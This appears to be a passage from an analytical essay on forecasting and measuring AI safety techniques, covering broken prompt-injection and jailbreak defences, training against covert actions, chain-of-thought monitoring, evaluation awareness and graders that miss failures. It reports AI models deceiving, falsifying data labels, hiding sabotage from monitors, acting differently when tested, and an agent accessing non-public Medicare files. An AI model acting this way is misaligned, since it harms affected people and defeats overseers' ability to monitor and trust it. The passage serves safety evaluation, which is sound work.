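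Similar trials would be harder to arrange for AI safety techniques. DellaVigna and Pope could compare forecasts because all their treatments used the same task and the same measure of success. An equivalent safety trial would train a separate copy of the same model with each of 30 techniques and run the same tests on every copy. Forecasters would see the results for three other techniques before making their predictions. Roughly 30 techniques are needed to detect a correlation of 0.5 between forecasts and results, provided the techniques are different enough to count as independent cases.

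The treatments would also have to stay fixed. Forecasters and participants read the same paragraph of instructions, but engineers often adjust a safety technique between the proposal and the test. A panel can deal with small adjustments by forecasting the effect of a frozen version of the code. The forecast would still be about today's model, and experts who earned high weights on such questions may not deserve them on questions about a much more capable model.

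## When the model or the threat changes after the forecast

A forecast that correctly predicts how a technique performs in a team's tests can still be wrong about how it performs a year later. By then, developers may have replaced the model or revised the technique, and attackers may have found a way around it. Users may also ask for different things, as some did after the release of GPT-5.4.

Developers may also retire the test that a forecast was about. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) includes a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. On a scale where 1 is perfect, scores rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 0.971 for GPT-5.2, 0.998 for GPT-5.4 and 1.000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company then retired the test because recent models had saturated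 it, so a forecast of Astra's score could not be checked. GPT-5.6 Sol was still vulnerable to prompt injection despite its perfect score. In a harder test by the security company Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed an estimated 27.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent of the time against Astra.

### A bad forecast or a changed system

In an invented example, a team forecasts that a filter on a model's answers will cut its failures by 70 percent. A year later, both the model and the filter are new, and the filter cuts failures by only 40 percent. The 30-point shortfall could come from a bad forecast, the change of model or the change of filter. Three runs can separate these causes if they all use the same 10,000 conversations and the same grader.

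| Run | Failures without the filter | Failures removed | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter, old model | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| Old filter, new model | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| New filter, new model | 60 | 24 | 40% |

The team forecast how well the old filter would work on the old model, so the forecasting error is 70 − 65 = 5 points. That error may be noise, because a cut of 65 percent measured on 200 failures has a 95 percent interval from 58 to 71 percent. Changing the model reduced the cut in failures by 35 points, and revising the filter increased it by 10.

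The filter may be as effective as before. Suppose that 150 of the old model's failures are blatant and 50 are subtle, and that the filter catches 80 percent of the blatant ones and 20 percent of the subtle ones, which gives the 65 percent cut. The new model makes only 10 blatant failures but still makes 50 subtle ones. The filter catches the same share of each kind, yet its overall cut falls to 30 percent because most of the remaining failures are the subtle ones it usually misses. Users are still better off, since 42 failures now reach them instead of 70. Unlike the forecast of the overall cut, a forecast of the share caught for each kind of failure would have stayed accurate when the model changed.

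The split between model and filter depends on the order of the runs. If the new filter's only improvement is that it catches 32 percent of subtle failures, it would cut the old model's failures by 68 percent. The revised filter then adds 3 points to the reduction on the old model and 10 on the new one, while the change of model lowers the reduction by 28 points with the new filter and 35 with the old one. Both ways of dividing the total are correct. A team that can also test the new filter on the old model can report both, or report the averages, 6.5 points for the filter and 31.5 for the model.

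### Published defences, attacked again

Likewise, if researchers keep the defence and the model fixed and change only the attack, any drop in performance comes from the new attack. Much of the published evidence comes from tests of this kind, which go back to work on protecting image classifiers from altered pictures.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine such defences from one major conference. Seven relied on an effect that makes the usual attack algorithms fail without making the classifier robust, and attacks designed with this in mind could get around it. It then became standard to test a defence against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that particular defence. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen more published defences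 whose developers had tried to test them this way.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise with 12 defences for language models, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The table lists four whose earlier results can be compared with the new ones.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, earlier test | Attacks that succeeded, re-test |
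|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | near zero | all |

Nasr and colleagues produced the 1 percent figures themselves, by running a benchmark's standard attacks. The other earlier figures come from the original developers.

The remaining defences did little better. Attacks succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and up to 98 percent of the time against RPO. Three of the four detectors of suspicious text let through more than 90 percent of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71 percent. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker did not know how it worked and 95 percent when the attacker did. Publishing how a defence works can therefore make its success rate out of date.

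These rates describe a determined attacker with a lot of computing power and often with feedback on each attempt. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The rates don't show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, and they accept that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. But their automated attacks weren't the strongest available. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while human participants in a competition collectively succeeded every time.

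### Whether a robustness figure is a forecast

MetaSecAlign's 2 percent measures how one set of attacks did against one version of a defence, and no later attack can make that measurement false. It becomes a forecast when someone uses it to predict how the defence will do against attacks nobody has tried yet, which is usually why people want the number.

If the developers had forecast a 2 percent probability of success in each scenario, the re-test would give that forecast a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible. But scoring them this way would be unfair unless they had said which future attackers they meant, how long the figure would hold and what would count as a failure. The criticism is fairer for the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, because the developers of those defences had at least tried to measure what an adaptive attacker could do.

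The record is more useful as a baseline. None of the 12 language-model defences withstood strong adaptive attacks, so a forecast of whether the next one will should start from a low probability. The 95 percent interval for zero successes out of 12 extends to 24 percent. This interval is only approximate, because Nasr and colleagues didn't choose the defences at random and several of the detectors work similarly.

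Complete products with several layers of safeguards may be harder to break than single defences. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, reports a test of four leading models under identical conditions. FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology, at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost of finding one above $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools. For some models, an expert attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, so the results don't contradict those of Nasr and colleagues.

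Capability is also a weak predictor of how well a model will resist jailbreaks. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that it accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance between models. The amount of work the developer has put into safeguards is probably a better predictor.

### Training against covert actions

Techniques can also become less effective when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a way to train models not to take covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters for a task). With Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read rules against deception and reason about them before acting. Other researchers independently built the test environments so that the tests would differ from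 the training.

| Test | Before training | After training | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 97% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Deception in chats resembling real use | 31.4% | 14.2% | 55% |

A forecast of the third result based on the first two would have been about 42 points too optimistic, even with the same model. OpenAI warns that the chat test uses a different method, so the cuts are not directly comparable. It also found that the trained models were more likely to recognise a test, which may explain part of the larger cuts.

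It is difficult to measure this technique's effect in later models. A low rate of covert actions in a new model is evidence that the 2025 training works only if the new model received it, and a proper test would compare that model with a copy trained without it. System cards mostly report how the finished model behaves after many changes at once. OpenAI credits Astra's behavior to improvements ranging from the choice of pre-training data to the grading of answers during later training.

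The rates are also hard to compare because they depend on the tests used and on how deception is defined. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the average rate of covert actions over 24 environments was 2.46 percent for GPT-5 and 5.12 percent for o3, which scored 13 percent in the other set of tests. When Apollo adopted a stricter definition of deception in one environment, the rate there dropped from 57 to 2.1 percent. If those were GPT-5's rates and every environment counted equally, this change alone lowered its average by 2.3 percentage points, nearly halving it.

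In a more useful comparison from the same evaluation, a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5 (usually meaning one without the normal safety training) took covert actions 28.36 percent of the time. The released version's rate was 91 percent lower. Because both are versions of one model and took the same tests, the gap is a reasonable estimate of the overall effect of GPT-5's safety training, though it doesn't show how much any single technique contributed.

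For later models, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises results mostly as comparisons with other recent models. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 had low rates of covert deception, comparable to those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2. In July, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Such comparisons are good for detecting a sudden increase but could miss a slow one, since each model would differ little from the one before.

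The September 2026 results for Astra, by contrast, show a sudden, large improvement on one task. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for testing and found that Astra often mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. None of these results shows whether the 2025 training would still cut covert actions by 97 percent in a current model.

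### Reading a model's reasoning

A monitor can become less effective even if nobody changes it. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers use another model to check it for signs of misbehaviour. This works only as long as those signs appear in the chain of thought.

In April 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's chain of thought was about as easy to monitor as those of earlier GPT-5 models. It also measured controllability, or how often a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. A low score is better, because a model that can change its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something from a monitor. In chains of thought 50,000 characters long, GPT-5.2 followed the instructions 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 0.2 percent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI concluded that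 this gave it more confidence in monitoring.

That was a reasonable conclusion about GPT-5.5, but the trend would have been a poor forecast for the next two models. The figures below are for shorter chains of thought, of 750 to 1,250 tokens (pieces of words), which are easier to control.

| Model | Chains of thought successfully controlled |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

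OpenAI also reports that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra tends to write less and leave out evidence the monitor needs. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. A monitor given only the models' actions and outputs did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a monitor that was also given their reasoning generally did worse on Astra.

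OpenAI used the same monitor for both models in this comparison, so the difference comes from the models. Comparing the April and September reports is less reliable because the monitor changed from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and by April OpenAI had already dropped two of the original tests because of grading problems. In April, OpenAI's monitor for coding agents caught 100.0 and 99.1 percent of cases in two sabotage tests. In September, OpenAI changed one of these tests by telling the model to hide sabotage from the monitors. Astra sometimes avoided the most urgent level of alert, though it almost never escaped a specialised monitor that saw everything. Running the April version on Astra would help show how much of the change comes from the model and how much from the harder test.

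OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports this decline alongside better results on most alignment tests. Whether users are safer overall depends on the size of each change. If a new model fails half as often but the monitor misses three times as large a share of its failures, the number of uncaught failures rises by half. A forecast for only the model or only the monitor wouldn't show this increase.

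OpenAI doesn't yet know why controllability rose. It is fairly confident that it did not directly train the model on how its reasoning looks, and it found that controllability increased as Astra's reinforcement learning went on. Until the cause is known, forecasters have little basis for predicting whether controllability will rise or fall in the next model.

### Forecasts that allow for change

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by naming the model. "Version 2 of this filter will cut model X's failures by 70 percent" does not become wrong when the developer releases model Y. But the developer probably wants to know about model Y, so it needs a separate forecast of how much of the effect will carry over. In the invented example, the old filter kept 46 percent (30/65) of its effect on the new model. Forecasters could use a record of such figures for many techniques to decide how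 far to discount the next technique's effect when the model changes.

A forecast about a defence should also describe the attacker, including how many attempts they get, how much they can spend and what they know about the defence. FAR.AI's leaderboard does some of this by giving a cost in dollars and testing against a numbered version of its standard, which FAR.AI plans to raise as attacks improve. This makes results comparable, but only for attackers who use the same tools. A developer can also reserve some attacks only for testing. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests for Astra, half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to train the model.

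Keeping frozen copies of the technique, the test and the grader makes it possible to do the extra runs later. OpenAI reruns older models for each new system card, but it uses the latest versions of those models, so the scores may differ from those it published at launch. Frozen copies cost money to store and run, and outside researchers may lose access to an old model. Testing a frozen copy against new attacks can also make a defence look worse than it is, because a real defender would respond to those attacks.

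An expiry date limits how long a forecast is supposed to hold. If attackers have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a way around a filter, the filter has a 73 percent chance of lasting three months but only a 28 percent chance of lasting a year. The forecaster has to choose the date in advance, because otherwise they could dismiss any bad result by saying the forecast had expired. A forecast with a short expiry date is less likely to turn out wrong, but it is also less useful for deciding what to build, because a technique may take longer than three months to develop.

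Finally, analysts can score forecasts separately for each generation of models, which shows whether forecasters are still accurate or owe their good record to older models. But this makes each sample smaller. Thirty techniques spread evenly over five generations leave six in each, too few to show much about a forecaster's skill. A hierarchical statistical model can make up for some of this, but only if earlier AI models are still a good guide to the new one, and for the controllability of reasoning they stopped being one in less than five months.

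## Failures that the measurement does not see

Freezing copies of a model, a test and a grader makes a measurement repeatable, but the grader may miss the same failures every time. The checks described so far mostly treat the measured outcome as the truth. In an invented example, a technique halves a model's true failure rate but makes the remaining failures harder to notice, so the grader's detection rate (the share of true failures it catches) drops from 80 to 40 percent.

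| | Before (%) | After (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 2.0 | 1.0 | −50% |
| Failures the grader catches | 1.6 | 0.4 | −75% |
| Failures the grader misses | 0.4 | 0.6 | +50% |

A forecaster who predicted a 75 percent cut would get a perfect score, while one who predicted the true 50 percent would appear to be off by 25 percentage points. Users are better off overall, but unnoticed failures have become more common.

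The measured rate is the true rate times the detection rate, so

measured share remaining = true share remaining × (detection rate after / detection rate before)

In the example, that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the grader had caught 40 percent of failures both times, it would have understated both failure rates but measured the cut correctly. So a forecast of the cut goes wrong only if the technique changes the detection rate, but a forecast of the failure rate goes wrong whenever the grader misses any failures.

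A technique can lower the detection rate without teaching a model to hide anything. If it removes only failures that the grader can catch, the 0.4 percent that the grader misses does not change, the detection rate falls to 60 percent, and the measured cut is 62.5 percent. Developers who try many versions of a technique and keep the one with the lowest measured failure rate will tend to get this result. The example in the table is worse because hidden failures increased, which could happen if training taught the model to word the same lie more subtly.

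False alarms usually make a reduction look smaller. If the grader also flags 0.5 percent of the harmless replies, the measured rates become 2.09 and 0.90 percent, a reduction of 57 percent. The two errors nearly cancel here, but only by chance. Proxy measures such as multiple-choice answers add further errors. If one grader produced both the forecast and the outcome, as in OpenAI's deployment simulations, a match between them can't show whether any of these errors are present.

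### What a clean test rules out

A test in which nothing goes wrong still leaves some failure rates plausible. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the upper end of the range:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no failures in 100,000 replies, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003 percent. Sheahan and Carroll give the same figure for their tests on public conversations. In those tests, a failure that occurred at that rate had a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replies.

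The bound also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches 40 percent of them, the bound rises to 0.0075 percent. It rises much further if the trials are not independent. For example, if the 100,000 replies are 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, up to 0.3 percent of all prompts could cause a failure every time.

Tests that find no failures are also poor at separating good forecasts from bad ones. Suppose one forecast puts the failure rate at one in 100,000 and another puts it at one in a million. The chance of seeing no failures in 100,000 trials is 37 percent if the first forecast is right and 90 percent if the second is. That result is only about 2.5 times as likely under the second forecast, even though the predicted rates differ by a factor of ten.

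Rare and severe failures are the hardest to rule out. Ruling out a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would take about 30 million conversations without a failure. The bound on the failure rate also does not account for severity, because a rude reply and a deleted database each count as one failure.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the riskier conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. For example, if a failure could occur only in the 1 percent of conversations where a model has access to important files, 100,000 replies from that group without a failure would lower the upper bound on the overall failure rate to 0.00003 percent. The approach requires knowing where the failure could occur, and Williams and colleagues warn that it may not work for failures that come with a new ability, because old conversations may never trigger them.

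None of these calculations covers failures that depend on whether the model is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 percent of them. Then only 1,000 of 100,000 clean tests provide information about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3 percent. If it recognises every test, there is no bound. A recognition rate this high is possible, since GPT-5.2 identified almost every conventional test when OpenAI asked it to. But a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it is answering, or may behave the same either way.

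### How often models recognise a test

The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, did so in 10 to 15 percent of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3 percent for earlier models. In 2026, Williams and colleagues found reasoning about being tested in 1.2 percent of GPT-5.2's replies in one group of alignment tests and 26.8 percent in another, compared with 0.018 percent in real use.

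Ordinary training may be enough to make models mention testing more often. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* used saved checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3.1 and found that these mentions increased by a factor of about 1.5, on average, during reinforcement learning.

Counting mentions can be badly misleading, though. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

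| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

A forecast that the newer model would be less aware of tests would be right by the first measure and wrong by the second. If the second measure is correct, mentions caught the equivalent of 88 percent of the awareness in Opus 4.5 but only 5 percent in Opus 4.6. The second measure also has a weakness, because its question may prompt a model to consider something it hadn't considered.

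Researchers also look for signs of evaluation awareness in a model's activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed a direction in the activations of each of six open models from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". This direction distinguished test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Yet a grader found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies to test questions.

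The two measures also ranked individual prompts differently. Their rank correlation was below 0.19 for every model and layer, and for four of the six models it was no better than for a random direction. This could mean that models often recognise tests without mentioning them. But the test questions came from benchmarks and the real conversations from WildChat, so the direction may partly distinguish two styles of text. An AUROC of 0.7 is also too low to determine whether a model recognised a particular test.

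### How recognition changes measured misbehaviour

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. Experimenters check whether it does by changing the model's awareness of the test while keeping the question the same. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studied how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The note greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models. Real tests are rarely labelled so plainly, so an ordinary test probably has a smaller effect.

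Other experimenters alter a model's activations instead of its prompt. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that this significantly changed safety behaviour, but in different ways for different models. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested, some misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and the effects on other tests were limited, according to the company's report as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would also protect real users. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic again reported "only modest behavioral effects" from signs of evaluation awareness, but called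 them a trend worth watching.

Awareness of being tested can even make measured behaviour worse. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning on a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. This is a correlation, and the prompts that suggest one kind of test may differ in other ways from those that suggest the other. The Olmo study controlled for such differences by comparing replies to the same question, and found that the link between mentioning a test and refusing varied widely during training.

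These results don't support any standard correction, such as doubling every measured failure rate. But even if recognising a test changes a model's behaviour only modestly, it can distort a forecast when a technique makes tests easier to recognise, as OpenAI's training against covert actions apparently did. In an invented example, a model fails 2 percent of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and 1 percent when it does. A technique raises its recognition rate from 20 to 60 percent and changes nothing else. The measured failure rate falls from 1.8 to 1.4 percent, a 22 percent drop, although the technique does nothing for users.

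According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator refused to assess the alignment of one leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable. A forecast of that assessment could not have been checked, because there was no result to compare it with.

### An incident that took months to surface

Failures outside tests can also go unnoticed. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found this in a review of its models' behaviour, which it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

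Documents later tabled in Australia's parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises, show how long discovery took:

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens the files (19 June in Canberra) | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the Australian agency responsible | 84 |
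| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 89 |

A forecast that no OpenAI agent would gain such access in June would have looked correct in July. If one forecaster had given the event a 2 percent chance and another had given it 30 percent, their Brier scores in July would have been 0.0004 and 0.09, and the first forecaster would have seemed much better. After September, the scores would be 0.96 and 0.49, although neither the forecasts nor the event had changed.

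When the score changes depends on the resolution rule. A rule based on OpenAI's internal records would have reversed the result by mid-August, while one based on public reports would not have reversed it until Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach in late September.

The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and OpenAI began it only because of a different incident, the attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack, the forecast might still count as correct. The agent was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, so the incident is not evidence about how well those safeguards work.

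### Planting failures with known answers

A team can estimate a grader's detection rate by planting failures and counting how many the grader catches. In the first example, the grader measured a failure rate of 0.4 percent after the technique. If it catches 40 of 100 planted failures, the estimated true rate is 0.4 percent divided by 0.4, or 1 percent. The 95 percent interval for the detection rate runs from 31 to 50 percent, which puts the true rate between 0.8 and 1.3 percent, ignoring the noise in the measured rate. The team has to plant failures both before and after it applies the technique, or it will miss the change in the detection rate.

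This assumes that planted failures are as easy to catch as natural ones. If the grader catches only 20 percent of the natural failures, the true failure rate is still 2 percent, so the technique has not reduced it.

The same idea can test people who audit a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams found it. Such audits can therefore work, but three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 30 to 95 percent. Auditors in such an exercise also have more reason to expect a problem than staff doing a routine check.

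Donnelly and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to keep any mention of tests or of the sign out of its reasoning. They used the sign as ground truth for evaluating methods that try to detect the model's awareness of being tested from its activations before the sign appears. They tried ten linear probes, 22 readouts from a tool that translates activations into words, and copies of the original model trained to answer questions about activations, but none detected the awareness reliably.

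That result is discouraging for anyone hoping to correct test results by reading a model's activations, but the answer key is also incomplete.

| Type of question | Sign appears, no statement about testing | Sign appears, model told it is being evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Tests of misbehaviour by agents | 0.2% | 0.4% |

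In the tests of agents, the sign was almost always missing even when the system prompt said that the interaction was an evaluation. Either the model didn't believe the statement or the sign doesn't work in that setting. The answer key is therefore most useful for exam questions, although safety researchers worry most about agents. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, which describes a similar experiment, states the underlying assumption that the planted behaviour must result only from evaluation awareness.

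### Using several detectors

Two detectors can give an estimate of how many failures both have missed. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one detector finds a failures, another finds b, and m are on both lists, then

estimated total = a × b / m

Suppose a model has 100 failures in a set of conversations. One detector finds 60, the other finds 40, and 24 are on both lists. The formula correctly gives 100. Together the detectors find 76 different failures and miss the other 24.

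The formula assumes that the detectors are independent. If they share a weakness, they agree more often, and the formula underestimates how many failures they both missed. For example, if both are good at spotting the same blatant failures, the overlap might be 36. The detectors would then have found 64 different failures out of an estimated total of 67, so only three would seem to be missing when the actual number is 36.

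Independent grading is hard to achieve when language models do most of it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluators in Anthropic's assessment came largely from the same model family as the model they assessed, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. When Sheahan and Carroll replaced their judge with o3, another OpenAI model, the ranking of 15 models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.97). This rules out a quirk of one judge as the explanation for the ranking, but any preference that OpenAI's models share would affect both rankings.

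A better second detector would use a different kind of evidence, such as user complaints or the security logs of systems that an agent contacted. Even this evidence may miss failures. In the Medicare case, Albanese said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

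### Scoring later, or without an outcome

If failures take months to surface, a team can publish a provisional score and revise it on dates fixed in advance. The team might score the Medicare forecast as provisionally correct in July, then review that score after six months and again after two years. It should keep every version of the score so readers can see how much late discoveries changed it.

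Revisions of this kind mostly add failures, since investigators often discover overlooked ones but rarely find that a confirmed one didn't happen. Recent forecasts of "no failure" will therefore look better than old ones, even if forecasters haven't improved. Comparing scores calculated the same length of time after each event, for example six months, is fairer.

Records of how long past incidents took to discover can also help correct recent counts. If half of all known incidents were discovered within three months, a team that knows of four incidents after three months can expect to find about eight eventually. But this assumes that people keep looking equally hard, and it leaves out incidents that nobody ever finds. A company whose score gets worse with every discovery has a reason to stop looking, so someone else should probably decide how long the search continues.

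Some forecasts will never have a usable outcome. For these, Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters try to predict the forecasts of another skilled group. A forecaster might score better the closer they come to that group's median. If the groups work separately and have no other way to coordinate, each forecaster's best strategy may be to work out the most reasonable answer and assume that the others will do the same.

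Reciprocal scoring fails when a forecaster has good reason to think the others are wrong. It can discourage careless individual errors, but it can't detect an error that everyone shares. Suppose everyone has seen the measured cut of 75 percent from the first example, but one forecaster has studied the grader and correctly believes the true cut is 50 percent. If the other group's median is 75, that forecaster's squared error is 625 for reporting 50 and zero for reporting 75, so the only person who noticed the problem has a reason not to report it.

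The team could at least reveal such disagreements by asking each forecaster for both their own belief and their prediction of the other group's median. If the two are far apart, the forecaster thinks the others have missed something, and the team can ask why. But only the prediction of the median affects the score, so forecasters have no incentive to be careful when stating their own belief.

When a technique's true effect can be found, but only with a lot of work, random audits give forecasters a better incentive to report what they believe. A team could collect forecasts for 200 techniques, then choose 20 at random and have specialists read thousands of conversations for each. If only those 20 count towards the score, nobody knows beforehand which forecasts matter, so a forecaster who expects a 50 percent cut does best by reporting 50 percent every time. However, the specialists would have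 to catch what the grader misses, and they would still be reading conversations from a test that the model may have recognised as a test.
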